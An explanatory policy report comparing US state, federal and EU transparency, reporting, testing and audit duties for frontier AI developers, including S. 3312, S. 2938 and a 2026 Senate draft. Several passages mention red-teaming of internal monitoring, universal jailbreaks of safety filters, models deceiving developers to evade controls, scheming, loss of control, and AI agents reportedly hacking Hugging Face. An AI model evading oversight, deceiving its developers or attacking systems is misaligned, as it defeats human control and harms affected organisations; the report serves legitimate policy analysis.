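# Transparency and Third-Party Audit Mandates for Frontier AI Companies, and How the Thune–Klobuchar Bill Compares

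## What disclosure, reporting, testing and audit duties each require

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have sought to hold these companies accountable for severe risks, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or a model that escapes its operators' control. In an early attempt in Congress, Senators John Thune (R-South Dakota) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) introduced S. 3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, in November 2023. The bill lapsed in January 2025 and became the starting point for a new Senate draft in 2026. Meanwhile, California, New York, Illinois and the EU have passed their own laws.

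The duties apply only to the companies each law covers. California's SB 53 (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a broad, adaptable model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose corporate group had revenue of more than $500 million the year before. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same two thresholds. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by more than forty researchers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) instead define the frontier by performance, including any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. They prefer that test because capability bears more directly on risk than computing power does.

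### What a developer knows and outsiders do not

The public sees the products a company releases and whatever the company writes about them, but companies also have models that nobody outside has used. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used inside their companies before release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). A company can also keep a model internal permanently for commercial reasons. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points to the advantage a company gains when a model automates scarce expertise, including AI research, and to uses that are too risky or too strategically important to offer customers. Outsiders don't know whether companies test these internal models as thoroughly as the ones they sell. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that internal models run under fewer safety constraints,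 but notes that this is speculation because so little information is public.

A company may also publish a test score without the exact conditions of the test, and Brundage and colleagues add that readers seldom learn whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Companies also keep security records internal, including who can access the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which attacks have worked, and how well the monitoring of internal models performs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities that he could not have discovered by chatting with the public product.

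Charnock and colleagues also want companies to report on their internal use of models, such as how long a model works before a person looks at what it has done, and what share of the changes to the next model's training a human expert reviews. They don't want all of this made public. Details of computing budgets would help competitors, and details of safeguards would help anyone trying to get round them. They suggest summaries for the public and fuller accounts, sent through secure channels, for regulators and trusted outside reviewers. Much of the argument over AI law is about which information to make public and whom to trust with the rest.

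### The four duties

Lawmakers have four main instruments, which differ in who produces the information, who receives it and who checks it.

| Duty | Who produces the information | Who receives it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer | Anyone | No one as a matter of course; journalists, researchers and rivals may challenge it |
| Confidential reporting to government | The developer | A government agency | The agency, as far as its staff and powers allow |
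| Government testing | Government testers, with access from the developer | The government and usually the developer | The testers, by their own measurements |
| Third-party audit | An independent auditor, working from the developer's records, systems and staff | The developer, and often a regulator or the public in redacted form | The auditor, and in some schemes a body that supervises auditors |

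Public disclosure duties usually cover two kinds of document. A safety framework explains how a company will find, measure and limit severe risks. A transparency report describes one model, its tests and their results, and companies normally publish it when they release the model. Confidential reports may be due on a regular schedule or after an event. Under California's SB 53, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months, and frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it.

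Illinois SB 315 combines publication, confidential reporting and a yearly audit in one statute. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, treats the audit as the main novelty, since neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires one.

### Evaluating a model, auditing a company

An evaluation measures something, typically what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working attack code or whether it deceives its users. An audit, though people often use the two terms interchangeably, examines records, systems and conduct against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. An auditor may well run evaluations as part of that work. Brundage and colleagues also distinguish verification, which means confirming that one particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power behind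 a model.

The difference matters because a model can pass its tests at a badly run company, where someone could then steal the weights or managers could overrule the safety team to meet a launch date. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes a narrow audit aimed at such failures. An outside reviewer need only check whether the company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good.

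Standards bodies also sort checks by who performs them. The IEC, the international body for electrical standards, defines a first-party check as one performed by the organisation that provides the object being checked. Self-certification is a first-party check with a formal declaration. A second party has an interest in the organisation it examines. The EU's railway agency, ERA, gives customers as its example, so a bank that sends engineers to inspect a model before buying it is a second party. A third party is external and independent. ANSI, the American standards institute, attributes the weight of third-party findings to the auditors' impartiality, which is also why companies like to use the "third-party" label.

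Two cases don't fit this scheme well. The first is government examination. ISO's draft auditing guide (2025) lists statutory and regulatory audits under "third party", so a government examination can qualify. But people debating AI law generally reserve "third-party audit" for private bodies and treat government testing separately. The second is evaluation by outsiders whom the developer invites in. They rely on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and their independence depends on who chooses and pays them.

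### One claim under each duty

Suppose a developer tests its model with and without safety filters. The model refuses nearly every dangerous request with the filters on, as in the finished product, but with them off, its answers are good enough to worry the biologists who grade them. If the developer then announces, "Our model does not give serious help in making a biological weapon," that claim describes only the finished product.

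"Serious" could refer to different thresholds here. SB 53 counts "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form. A developer could set its own threshold higher or lower, so the sentence might be true by one measure and false by another.

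A publication duty like California's would require a company to state its threshold in its framework and, in its transparency report, to summarise the tests, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The bare model's result could be left out of the summary or redacted. SB 53 permits redactions for public safety, which is a fair reason in this field because companies already hold back details of biological threat scenarios that an attacker could use. The company must describe and justify its redactions, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. If an omission makes its statement materially misleading, the company has broken the law, but enforcement depends on someone discovering the omission. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, argues that enforcement will have to rest on press reports,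 whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. SB 53 does make tips more likely by protecting employees who come forward, but ARI is right on the main point, that the act does not provide for routine inspection of the test records.

Through confidential reporting, officials can learn of dangers that are not public. If staff use the bare model in-house, the quarterly summary should cover the catastrophic risks of that use, though officials would still be relying on the company's summary of its own assessment. Incident reports add little here because California's definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to evade its controls. The company would not have to file an incident report about an alarming result in a biology test.

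Government testers would put their own questions to the model, providing the first evidence about the claim that the company did not write. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have done this kind of testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public versions of the filters that screen dangerous requests, and the testers found "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat safeguards across all kinds of requests. The companies then strengthened the filters. Such a jailbreak would disprove the example claim, since anyone who had it could use the product to reach the model without its safeguards. But testers can examine only what the developer gives them, and the developer may change the model a week later. If their job was only to test the model and not to read the files, they would also have no reason to notice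 a false statement about procedure, such as "independent biologists reviewed every answer".

Of the four duties, an audit with full access is the most likely to expose a company's misleading account of its own tests. The auditor would find both sets of results in the files, along with the draft announcement and perhaps an email about which result to mention. The auditor could also ask who saw the bare model's score before launch and whether the company took the steps its framework prescribes for such a score.

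Even so, an audit could miss a careless claim. If the framework calls for an easy test, and the company ran it and described it accurately, an auditor who checks compliance may find nothing wrong. A determined company might also hide information from the auditor. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance for audits. An auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. An accurate conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, but the Illinois audit is annual.

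### Why an audit duty takes more law

A reporting duty is comparatively simple to write, and it can work without anyone deciding what makes a good biology test. The state names the document, the recipient and the deadline, then penalises companies that fail to report or report falsely. In California, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement that the act forbids, or departs from its own framework. The ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company does not violate it by reasonably relying on a mediocre test and honestly reporting the results.

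An audit duty needs criteria for the auditor to check against. Under Illinois's act, auditors check whether a developer has met the requirements on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Since each developer writes its own framework, the rigour of the audit depends heavily on how demanding that framework is. The act also directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase with a settled meaning in accounting. But Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for frontier AI as nascent, and they want auditors to measure companies against industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies.

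Audit mandates also need rules on access, because without them auditors see only the documents the public sees. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted originals of whatever the company published. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises, accept limits on note-taking and keep them confidential.

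Audit duties also require qualified auditors. The Illinois act requires them to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Few firms have this experience. An earlier version of SB 53 also contained an audit duty, which would have started only in 2030 to give a "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Amendments removed that duty, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature.

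### Preemption and the path of a bill

Congress can override state laws such as these through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A valid federal statute prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* compares two 2026 drafts that differ in how much they would preempt. Senator Marsha Blackburn's would displace state rules only where they conflict with it. The "Great American AI Act" of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend state regulation aimed at AI development for three years. The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The breadth of the clause matters for audits because, if Congress required only reports and barred state rules on the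 same subject, Illinois's audit requirement would be displaced without a federal replacement.

In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". Agencies can sue or try to withhold federal money, but the laws remain in force until a court or Congress acts.

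A federal bill begins when a member introduces it in the House or the Senate. A committee usually studies and amends it. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Bills that have not passed when a two-year Congress ends lapse, as S. 3312 did. A discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill, has no legal standing. At the end of September 2026 the Senate talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. In early December lawmakers had still not agreed whether federal AI rules should displace state ones, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats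 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That Congress's unfinished bills lapse when it ends in the first days of January 2027.

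## The Thune–Klobuchar bill of 2023: transparency reports, risk assessments and self-certification

S. 3312 would have regulated AI systems according to their use, so building a very capable model would not by itself have triggered any of the bill's requirements. A large landlord that used an AI system to choose tenants might have had to submit a yearly report to the Department of Commerce. A company that used one to help run a power grid would have had to assess the risks and, once federal testing standards existed, certify that the system met them.

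These duties made up the second half of the bill. The first half dealt mostly with research, such as how to label AI-generated content and detect anomalous behaviour in AI systems.

### From introduction to lapse

Thune introduced the bill on 15 November 2023 with Klobuchar and four other members of the Senate Commerce Committee: Republicans Roger Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito and Democrats John Hickenlooper and Ben Ray Luján. The committee approved it on 31 July 2024, and Thune asked Majority Leader Chuck Schumer that day to bring it to the floor as soon as possible (Senator John Thune's office, 2024). No floor vote followed. Senator Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, formally reported the bill on 18 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in early January 2025.

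The bill dates from 2023, and Thune and Klobuchar do not appear to have reintroduced it in 2025. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (September 2026) listed a "revived" version among bills that lawmakers had announced but not yet introduced.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) is the bill as Thune introduced it. The committee replaced the entire text with a substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act* (2024). It kept the bill's structure but rewrote most of the definitions, which changed the bill's scope.

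### High-impact and critical-impact systems

A high-impact system makes decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. The substitute added government services to that list. A critical-impact system is one used, or intended for use, in collecting biometric data such as face scans without consent, in running critical infrastructure, or in criminal justice. Both definitions exclude systems that serve only the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. Both also include a condition about harm. In the 2023 text, the system had to pose a "significant risk" to safety or to constitutional rights.

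Under the 2023 text, a high-impact system had to be "specifically developed with the intended purpose" of making such decisions. Developers don't build general-purpose chatbots specifically to screen job applicants, so an employer who used one for that could have argued that the bill did not apply. The substitute uses "specifically deployed" instead, so coverage depends on how the employer uses the chatbot.

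The committee also rewrote the definition of "significant risk". The 2023 definition described harm to individuals that was severe, intense, likely and long-lasting. Read literally, it required all four, so an unlikely disaster did not count, however bad. In the substitute, a risk of severe harm is enough by itself, as is a high probability of substantial harm. This was probably the most important edit in the bill for dangers that are improbable but enormous.

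But the committee narrowed the condition on rights. A system no longer met it just by putting constitutional rights at risk; it had to violate them (or, if it was high-impact, violate rights under federal law). A company would be unlikely to file a report on the basis that its own system was unlawful, so most reports would have had to rest on the safety condition.

The substitute narrowed the range of infrastructure covered but broadened the test for critical-impact systems. The 2023 text covered all critical infrastructure and anything "space-based". The substitute covers only transportation, energy, electricity, communications, manufacturing, and water and hazardous materials, and only where the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined that the infrastructure is critical. Banks and hospitals are not on the list. A critical-impact system no longer has to make the decision itself. It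 can help to "facilitate" a human decision, so a system that advises a grid operator could count. A high-impact system still has to make the decision or substantially replace the person who would have made it.

### Developers and deployers

The bill separates developers, who build an AI system as a "baseline model", from deployers, who use or operate one for themselves or for others. Nearly all the duties fall on deployers. Under the substitute, a company also becomes a deployer if it substantially modifies a system or trains it on new data.

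The bill defines a "critical-impact AI organization" as a nongovernmental organization that deploys a critical-impact system. Its heaviest duties therefore don't apply to police departments or city-owned water utilities, though they could apply to contractors who run AI systems for those public bodies.

Both versions define a developer as someone other than the deployer of the same system. That suits a market in which one firm sells a model and another uses it, but OpenAI and Anthropic do both. The substitute adds a section that applies both sets of duties to a company that is both developer and deployer. This section does not fit well with the definition, though its intention is clear enough.

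### Transparency reports

The deployer of a high-impact system must send a transparency report to the Secretary of Commerce before deploying the system and every year after that. It must also send an update when it materially changes the system's purpose or the type of data the system processes or trains on.

In the U.S. Senate's 2023 text, the transparency report is about the product. In it, the deployer describes the system's purpose and intended uses, the data it takes in, any outside systems or datasets it relies on, and how the company will monitor it after launch. The deployer also describes the testing it did before each deployment to make sure the system was safe, reliable and effective, and, where available, the system's performance measures and known limitations.

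The substitute's report is mostly about risk management. The deployer explains its policies for "mapping, measuring, and managing" AI risks, how it sets its risk tolerance, which methods it uses to assess and track risk, and how it allocates resources. It still has to describe the system's capabilities and its expected costs and benefits, but the substitute drops the line about testing before each deployment. An official who read such a report would learn how the company tests its systems, but not necessarily what the tests found.

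The substitute also requires the Secretary to treat a company as compliant if it maintains risk-management policies in line with the rules or guidance of a relevant federal agency. The 2023 version only required the Secretary to prevent unnecessary duplication. Under both versions, a deployer does not have to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information. On its face, this exemption applies even to disclosure to the Commerce Department, and a company could plausibly claim that it covers internal test results.

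Developers must also disclose information, but to their customers. A developer that agrees to supply a deployer of a high-impact or critical-impact system must give the deployer the information it needs for its own report or assessment. This includes an overview of the training data, the model's size and architecture, a list of permitted and prohibited uses, and the model's known capabilities, limitations and risks. The substitute added "reasonably foreseeable" capabilities, limitations and risks.

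### Risk management assessments

The bill requires more for critical-impact systems. The company must carry out a risk management assessment at least 30 days before deployment and update it at least every two years. The company may conclude in an update that nothing significant has changed, but the substitute adds that this must be true.

The company then has 90 days from finishing the assessment to send the Secretary a report outlining it. If it finished on the last permitted day, 30 days before launch, it could file the report 60 days after launch, and Commerce might not read about the system's risks until then.

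The 2023 text set the deadline at 30 days before the company made the system "publicly available". Power companies don't make their control-room software available to the public, so the deadline might never have applied to some of the systems most central to the bill. The committee fixed this by adding the word "deployed".

An assessment must cover the company's risk policies, the system's structure and capabilities, the methods for measuring risk, and the resources that support this work. The company must show how it addresses each of them through a documented process of "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" (TEVV). That process includes tracking incidents and looking for emergent properties (behaviour that nobody designed into the system). The 2023 text lists "fair with harmful bias managed" among the qualities of a trustworthy system. The substitute replaces that phrase with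 protection of constitutional rights and compliance with federal law.

The Secretary may ask for more information about an assessment, but both versions bar the Secretary from keeping a system off the market because of what the assessment contains. The duty to answer these requests ends for each subject once a relevant standard exists, whether it comes from Commerce, another agency or a private standards body that the Secretary considers appropriate. Certification was meant to replace reporting one subject at a time.

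### Testing standards and self-certification

The bill required several steps before certification could begin. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary had to set up an advisory committee of no more than 15 people, with members from universities, AI companies, consumer groups and technology suppliers. The substitute added labour organisations. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary had to produce a three-year plan for certification. (The sponsors' press release calls it a five-year plan, but both texts specify three years.) Commerce could issue standards only after sending the plan to the advisory committee and to Congress, and it had to invite public comment on each standard.

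A standard would normally take effect 180 days to a year after Commerce issued it, and companies would have nothing to certify until then. If the bill had become law in December 2024 and Commerce had used its full year for the plan, the first standard could hardly have applied before mid-2026.

The standards had to be practicable and "stated in objective terms". In the 2023 text, they also had to align with any relevant standard already issued by a private standards body. The substitute requires only that they "not unintentionally contradict" such a standard, which would have let Commerce deliberately set stricter standards than industry's.

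Once a standard applied, the company itself would certify to the Secretary that its system complied. The 2023 text headed this provision "Self-Certification of compliance", and the committee dropped "Self-" from the heading but left the certifying to the company. A company would not be allowed to certify if it had "constructive knowledge" that the certificate was false or misleading in a material respect. Constructive knowledge covers what a company would have found out by taking reasonable care, so a company could not protect itself by choosing not to investigate.

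A company that discovers a breach of a standard must notify Commerce without undue delay, fix the problem, and report within ten days on what went wrong and what it did about it. This is the closest the bill comes to incident reporting, but a company whose system caused serious harm while complying with every standard would have nothing to report under this clause.

The Secretary could also temporarily exempt a system from a standard if the company applied. The Secretary would first have to find that the exemption served the public interest and would help develop or evaluate a feature at least as safe and secure as the standard required.

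### Penalties and investigations

For each violation, the Secretary may impose the greater of "an amount not to exceed $300,000" and, in the 2023 text, "twice the value of the transaction that is the basis of the violation". A company that builds a system for its own use has no transaction to double, and the substitute refers instead to the value of the "artificial intelligence system product deployed". Because $300,000 is trivial for a frontier company, the deterrent depends almost entirely on how that product is valued, which neither version explains.

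If a company intentionally breaks the law, the Secretary may ban it from deploying the kind of system involved. The 2023 bill applied this ban only to critical-impact systems, and the substitute extended it to high-impact ones. The Attorney General can also sue, on the Secretary's referral, to collect a penalty or stop a violation of the certification rules.

The substitute gave the Secretary an express power to investigate, which the 2023 text lacked. An investigation may begin with the Secretary's own discovery or a report from a company or a third party. But the clause doesn't mention subpoenas or inspections, and the same section preserves a deployer's right to withhold confidential business information.

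Developers remain hard to punish under the U.S. Senate's 2024 substitute. It includes developers of critical-impact systems among those the Secretary must act against, but its clauses on fines and bans still list only deployers.

### One model before release and on a power grid

In the earlier example, a model's answers worried the biologists once its developer had switched off its filters. If the developer had not released that model and only its own staff used it, to write software, S. 3312 would impose no reporting or certification duties for it. Neither definition mentions capability, computing power or weapons, so the biology results would make no difference. One clause of the 2023 text refers to a "critical-impact foundation model" (a foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others build), but the text never defines the term, and the committee removed it.

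Some internal uses could still trigger the bill. If the developer's personnel department let the model reject job applicants, in a way that met the condition about harm, the developer would be deploying a high-impact system. It would have to produce a transparency report on hiring but would still not have to report on biology.

Now suppose a private power company licenses the same model and lets it decide which districts lose electricity when the network is overloaded. Mistakes could put lives at risk, so this is very likely a critical-impact use. The power company has to do the assessment, report to Commerce, certify compliance once there are standards, and pay any fine. The developer has to give the power company documentation that covers the model's known capabilities and risks, so the power company might learn about the biology results even though no federal official has.

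If the AI developer instead operates the model for the power company as a service, the developer is itself a deployer. The power company is then an "end user" and has no duties, as long as the developer has filed the assessment and the power company does not substantially modify the model. If the developer fails to file, the power company may no longer meet the definition of an end user and could become responsible for the assessment.

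| Duty under the 2024 substitute | Unreleased model, in use by the developer's programmers | Private power company licenses the model and runs it | Developer runs the model for the power company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and report to Commerce | Nobody | Power company | Developer |
| Self-certification, once standards exist | Nobody | Power company | Developer |
| Documentation for the deployer | Nobody | Developer | Developer already holds it |
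| Fines | Nobody | Power company | Developer |

### Whether anyone outside checks, and what the public sees

Neither version requires an outside auditor. The company does the assessment, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and signs the certificate. It could hire an auditor, but the bill gives an auditor no role or right of access.

The substitute may leave a little room for outside testing. Commerce's certification plan has to include "a mechanism for determining compliance" with the standards, and the Secretary may learn of violations through "other means established through TEVV standards". The Secretary could perhaps have written outside testing into a standard, but would not have had to, and a later Secretary could have removed the requirement.

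Neither version of the bill requires companies to publish their transparency reports or risk assessments. Companies submit these documents to the Commerce Department, and the section on risk assessments does not permit the Secretary to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information from the assessments. The process for exempting a system from a standard would have been more public, because the Secretary would have had to announce each application and publish each decision with reasons.

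Online platforms must tell users when content they see was produced by a generative AI system, the only disclosure the bill requires companies to make directly to the public. The 2023 version applied to websites and apps generally, including search engines, but exempted small firms and non-profit research. The substitute covers only platforms that mainly host content from their users, such as social networks, so it probably would not have covered a stand-alone chatbot.

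### The case for a light scheme

The sponsors presented this restraint as a strength. In *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), published by his office, Senator John Thune called for "basic rules of the road" that would protect consumers and limit government intervention. Wicker praised a "light-touch framework" and warned against crushing a promising technology with burdensome rules. Klobuchar put more weight on the dangers and wanted safeguards for the riskiest applications, such as those in critical infrastructure. Kara Frederick of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, welcomed the bill as "narrowly targeted" and said it put transparency first in high-risk settings while leaving room for innovation.

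There is a good argument for regulating by use. The same model can draft a newsletter or switch off a hospital's electricity, and burdening both uses equally makes little sense. A power company also knows things the developer cannot, such as what happens on its network when a particular line fails. Congress would also not need to pick a computing threshold that might be out of date within a few years.

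But some dangers don't depend on how a company chooses to use a model. Someone may steal the model, or a customer may use it for a purpose that the seller forbids. In the summer of 2026, as WLRN notes, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. Those agents weren't running a power grid or a criminal court, and S. 3312 seems to contain no duty that would have applied to them beforehand.

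A separate objection to self-certification is that the company judges itself, and a company that wants to launch a product has an interest in finding that the product passes. The company also first decides whether its system is critical-impact. If it concludes that the risk to safety is not "significant", it files nothing, and Commerce has no list of systems to check that decision against.

In the bill's defence, the government would write the standards, a careless certificate would itself be a violation, and the substitute let the Secretary investigate. American car-safety law also relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles against federal standards, but the regulator buys cars and tests them too. S. 3312 contains no such testing programme, so Commerce would mostly have learned of a false certificate from a tip or an accident, and the bill does not protect employees who report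 one.

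## Government testing in the Senate: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 and the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft of 2026

Almost two years after Thune and Klobuchar introduced S. 3312, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) proposed that the government test AI models itself. Under S. 2938, which they introduced on 29 September 2025, developers would have to open their most powerful models to the Department of Energy or keep them off the market. In 2026, Thune and Klobuchar instead worked with Senator Ted Cruz (R-Texas) on a new draft that would reportedly have let federal officials demand evidence of safety from AI companies. The senators had not released the text by September, so its contents are known only from press reports.

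### Which models and companies S. 2938 covers

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) applies to "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California uses the same figure, but S. 2938 has no revenue test limiting its duties to large companies. Anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use counts as a developer. A start-up that downloaded a free model above the threshold and substantially retrained it for legal work could therefore have the same duties as the company that built it.

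A company also counts as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run. This matters for models that companies keep in-house, most of which S. 3312 would not have covered. A system counts as advanced only if it "was trained" with that much computing power, so a company could argue that an unfinished model does not qualify, though a finished model clearly does even if it is never released.

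The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution approving it becomes law. That makes the computing threshold nearly as hard to change as a statute. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have expected this, since their bill directs the Secretary to propose ways for regulation to keep up with "algorithmic efficiency". But those proposals would go into a report to Congress and not change who was covered.

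### Handing over the model

S. 2938 would require the Energy Department to set up a testing programme within 90 days of enactment. Developers would have to participate and give the Secretary, on request, whatever materials the programme needs. These may include the model's code, training data and weights, and detailed information about its architecture and training.

With the weights, the department could test the model itself for months, without the company watching and with the safety filters off. In the earlier example, government testers would see the answers that worried the biologists, whatever the company had said about its finished product. The British and American testers who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters had to rely on what those companies agreed to share. S. 2938 would legally require companies to cooperate.

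Copying the weights onto government computers would also create a second place from which they could be stolen. The bill has no rules on how the department must store or protect what it collects, and no clause on trade secrets. However, the department already guards nuclear weapons designs. The Secretary may also request only what is "necessary to carry out the program", so some tests could perhaps run on the company's own computers.

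A developer that does not comply with these duties may not deploy its system. Deployment means providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, whether by selling it, releasing it or publishing it as open source. Internal use is not deployment, so the ban could not stop a company from using an untested model on its own software. But refusing to participate is a violation even if the company never deploys the model.

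The fine for either violation is at least $1 million per day, with no maximum. A company that stayed in violation for a year would owe at least $365 million, whereas California's Attorney General can seek no more than $1 million per violation. S. 2938 does not specify who would impose the fine or how a company could contest it.

### No pass mark

The bill bars companies that refuse to cooperate from releasing their models, but nothing in it allows the Secretary to reject a model, even a dangerous one. A developer could hand over everything, receive a report that its model would be very useful to terrorists, and release it the same day without breaking this law.

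It might not even have to wait for the report. The programme must "offer" testing, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not define participation. The department could argue that a developer has not participated until the tests are over, and the developer could reply that it has delivered everything the Secretary requested. Few companies would want to litigate the question while facing fines of $1 million a day.

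The Hawley–Blumenthal bill directs the programme to develop "proposed options" for oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The bill gives the Energy Secretary no power to take over a company. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, therefore overstates the bill when it claims that the Energy Department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it thought bad outcomes probable enough.

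Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post about the bill, was more accurate. It accepted that the department would have no regulatory authority over developers, but called the information demands and penalties together "a de facto regulatory scheme" and expected that scheme to grow into active regulation. It also noted that the bill provides no new funding. That is a practical weakness, since testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power and specialists whom AI companies are also trying to hire.

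### What the tests look for and who sees the results

The testers would collect data on how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, scheming (deceiving the people who built or run the system), threats to critical infrastructure, and use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which testers would struggle to measure by examining one model in a laboratory.

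Some of these definitions are very broad. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that wrote two pages when its user asked for one would technically qualify. S. 2938 has no numerical minimum like the one in California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the department would have to decide which failures deserved attention.

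The bill is more demanding about testing methods. The tests must match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques that the department expects in the real world, and the red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, must have expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors".

Outside assessors appear in only one provision of the bill. The programme must, "to the extent feasible", set up classified assessments by independent third parties, along with "blind model evaluations", which the bill does not define. The assessors would presumably need security clearances. The bill does not specify who would choose or pay them, or what standard they would apply, and the Secretary could leave them out if he or she found the assessments infeasible. It also gives them no right to examine a company's internal records, so they could report that a model was dangerous but might not discover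 that managers had ignored an earlier warning.

The developer receives a formal report on the risks that testers found and on the developer's own safety measures. Congress receives a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, with updates at least once a year. The plan must summarise the test results, recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. Neither the department nor the developer has to publish anything, so a hospital choosing between two models might never learn that one had done badly in testing.

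Testing first and writing the rules later has some merit, because a few years of government tests would give Congress much better material for writing audit criteria than it has now. In the meantime, though, the bill would not require a developer to act on an alarming result.

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, the day it was introduced. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action.

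### The senators' draft of 2026

Thune could not get S. 3312 to a floor vote in 2024, but by 2026 he controlled the floor schedule as majority leader, and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. Klobuchar told a hearing on 30 July that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

The most detailed accounts of the draft date from mid-September and are second-hand descriptions of a text that was still changing. Reuters reported on 15 September, citing a Senate aide and a lobbyist, that the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). On 14 September, Stan, also relying on Reuters, described a power to block unsafe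 models. The secretary could reportedly also have sent government auditors into a company, and federal courts would have had a role in blocking a model.

A "duty of care" is a legal obligation, like that of drivers and surgeons, to take reasonable precautions against harming others. It would have been a real change from S. 3312's self-certification and from California's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. A company can fully comply with a weak framework, but under a duty of care it would still have to show that its precautions were reasonable.

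Under such a duty, the developer in the biology example would have to justify its decision to release the model as well as describe the model and its tests accurately. The secretary could ask why release was reasonable when only a set of filters kept the public from getting the dangerous answers, and how long those filters had withstood skilled attackers.

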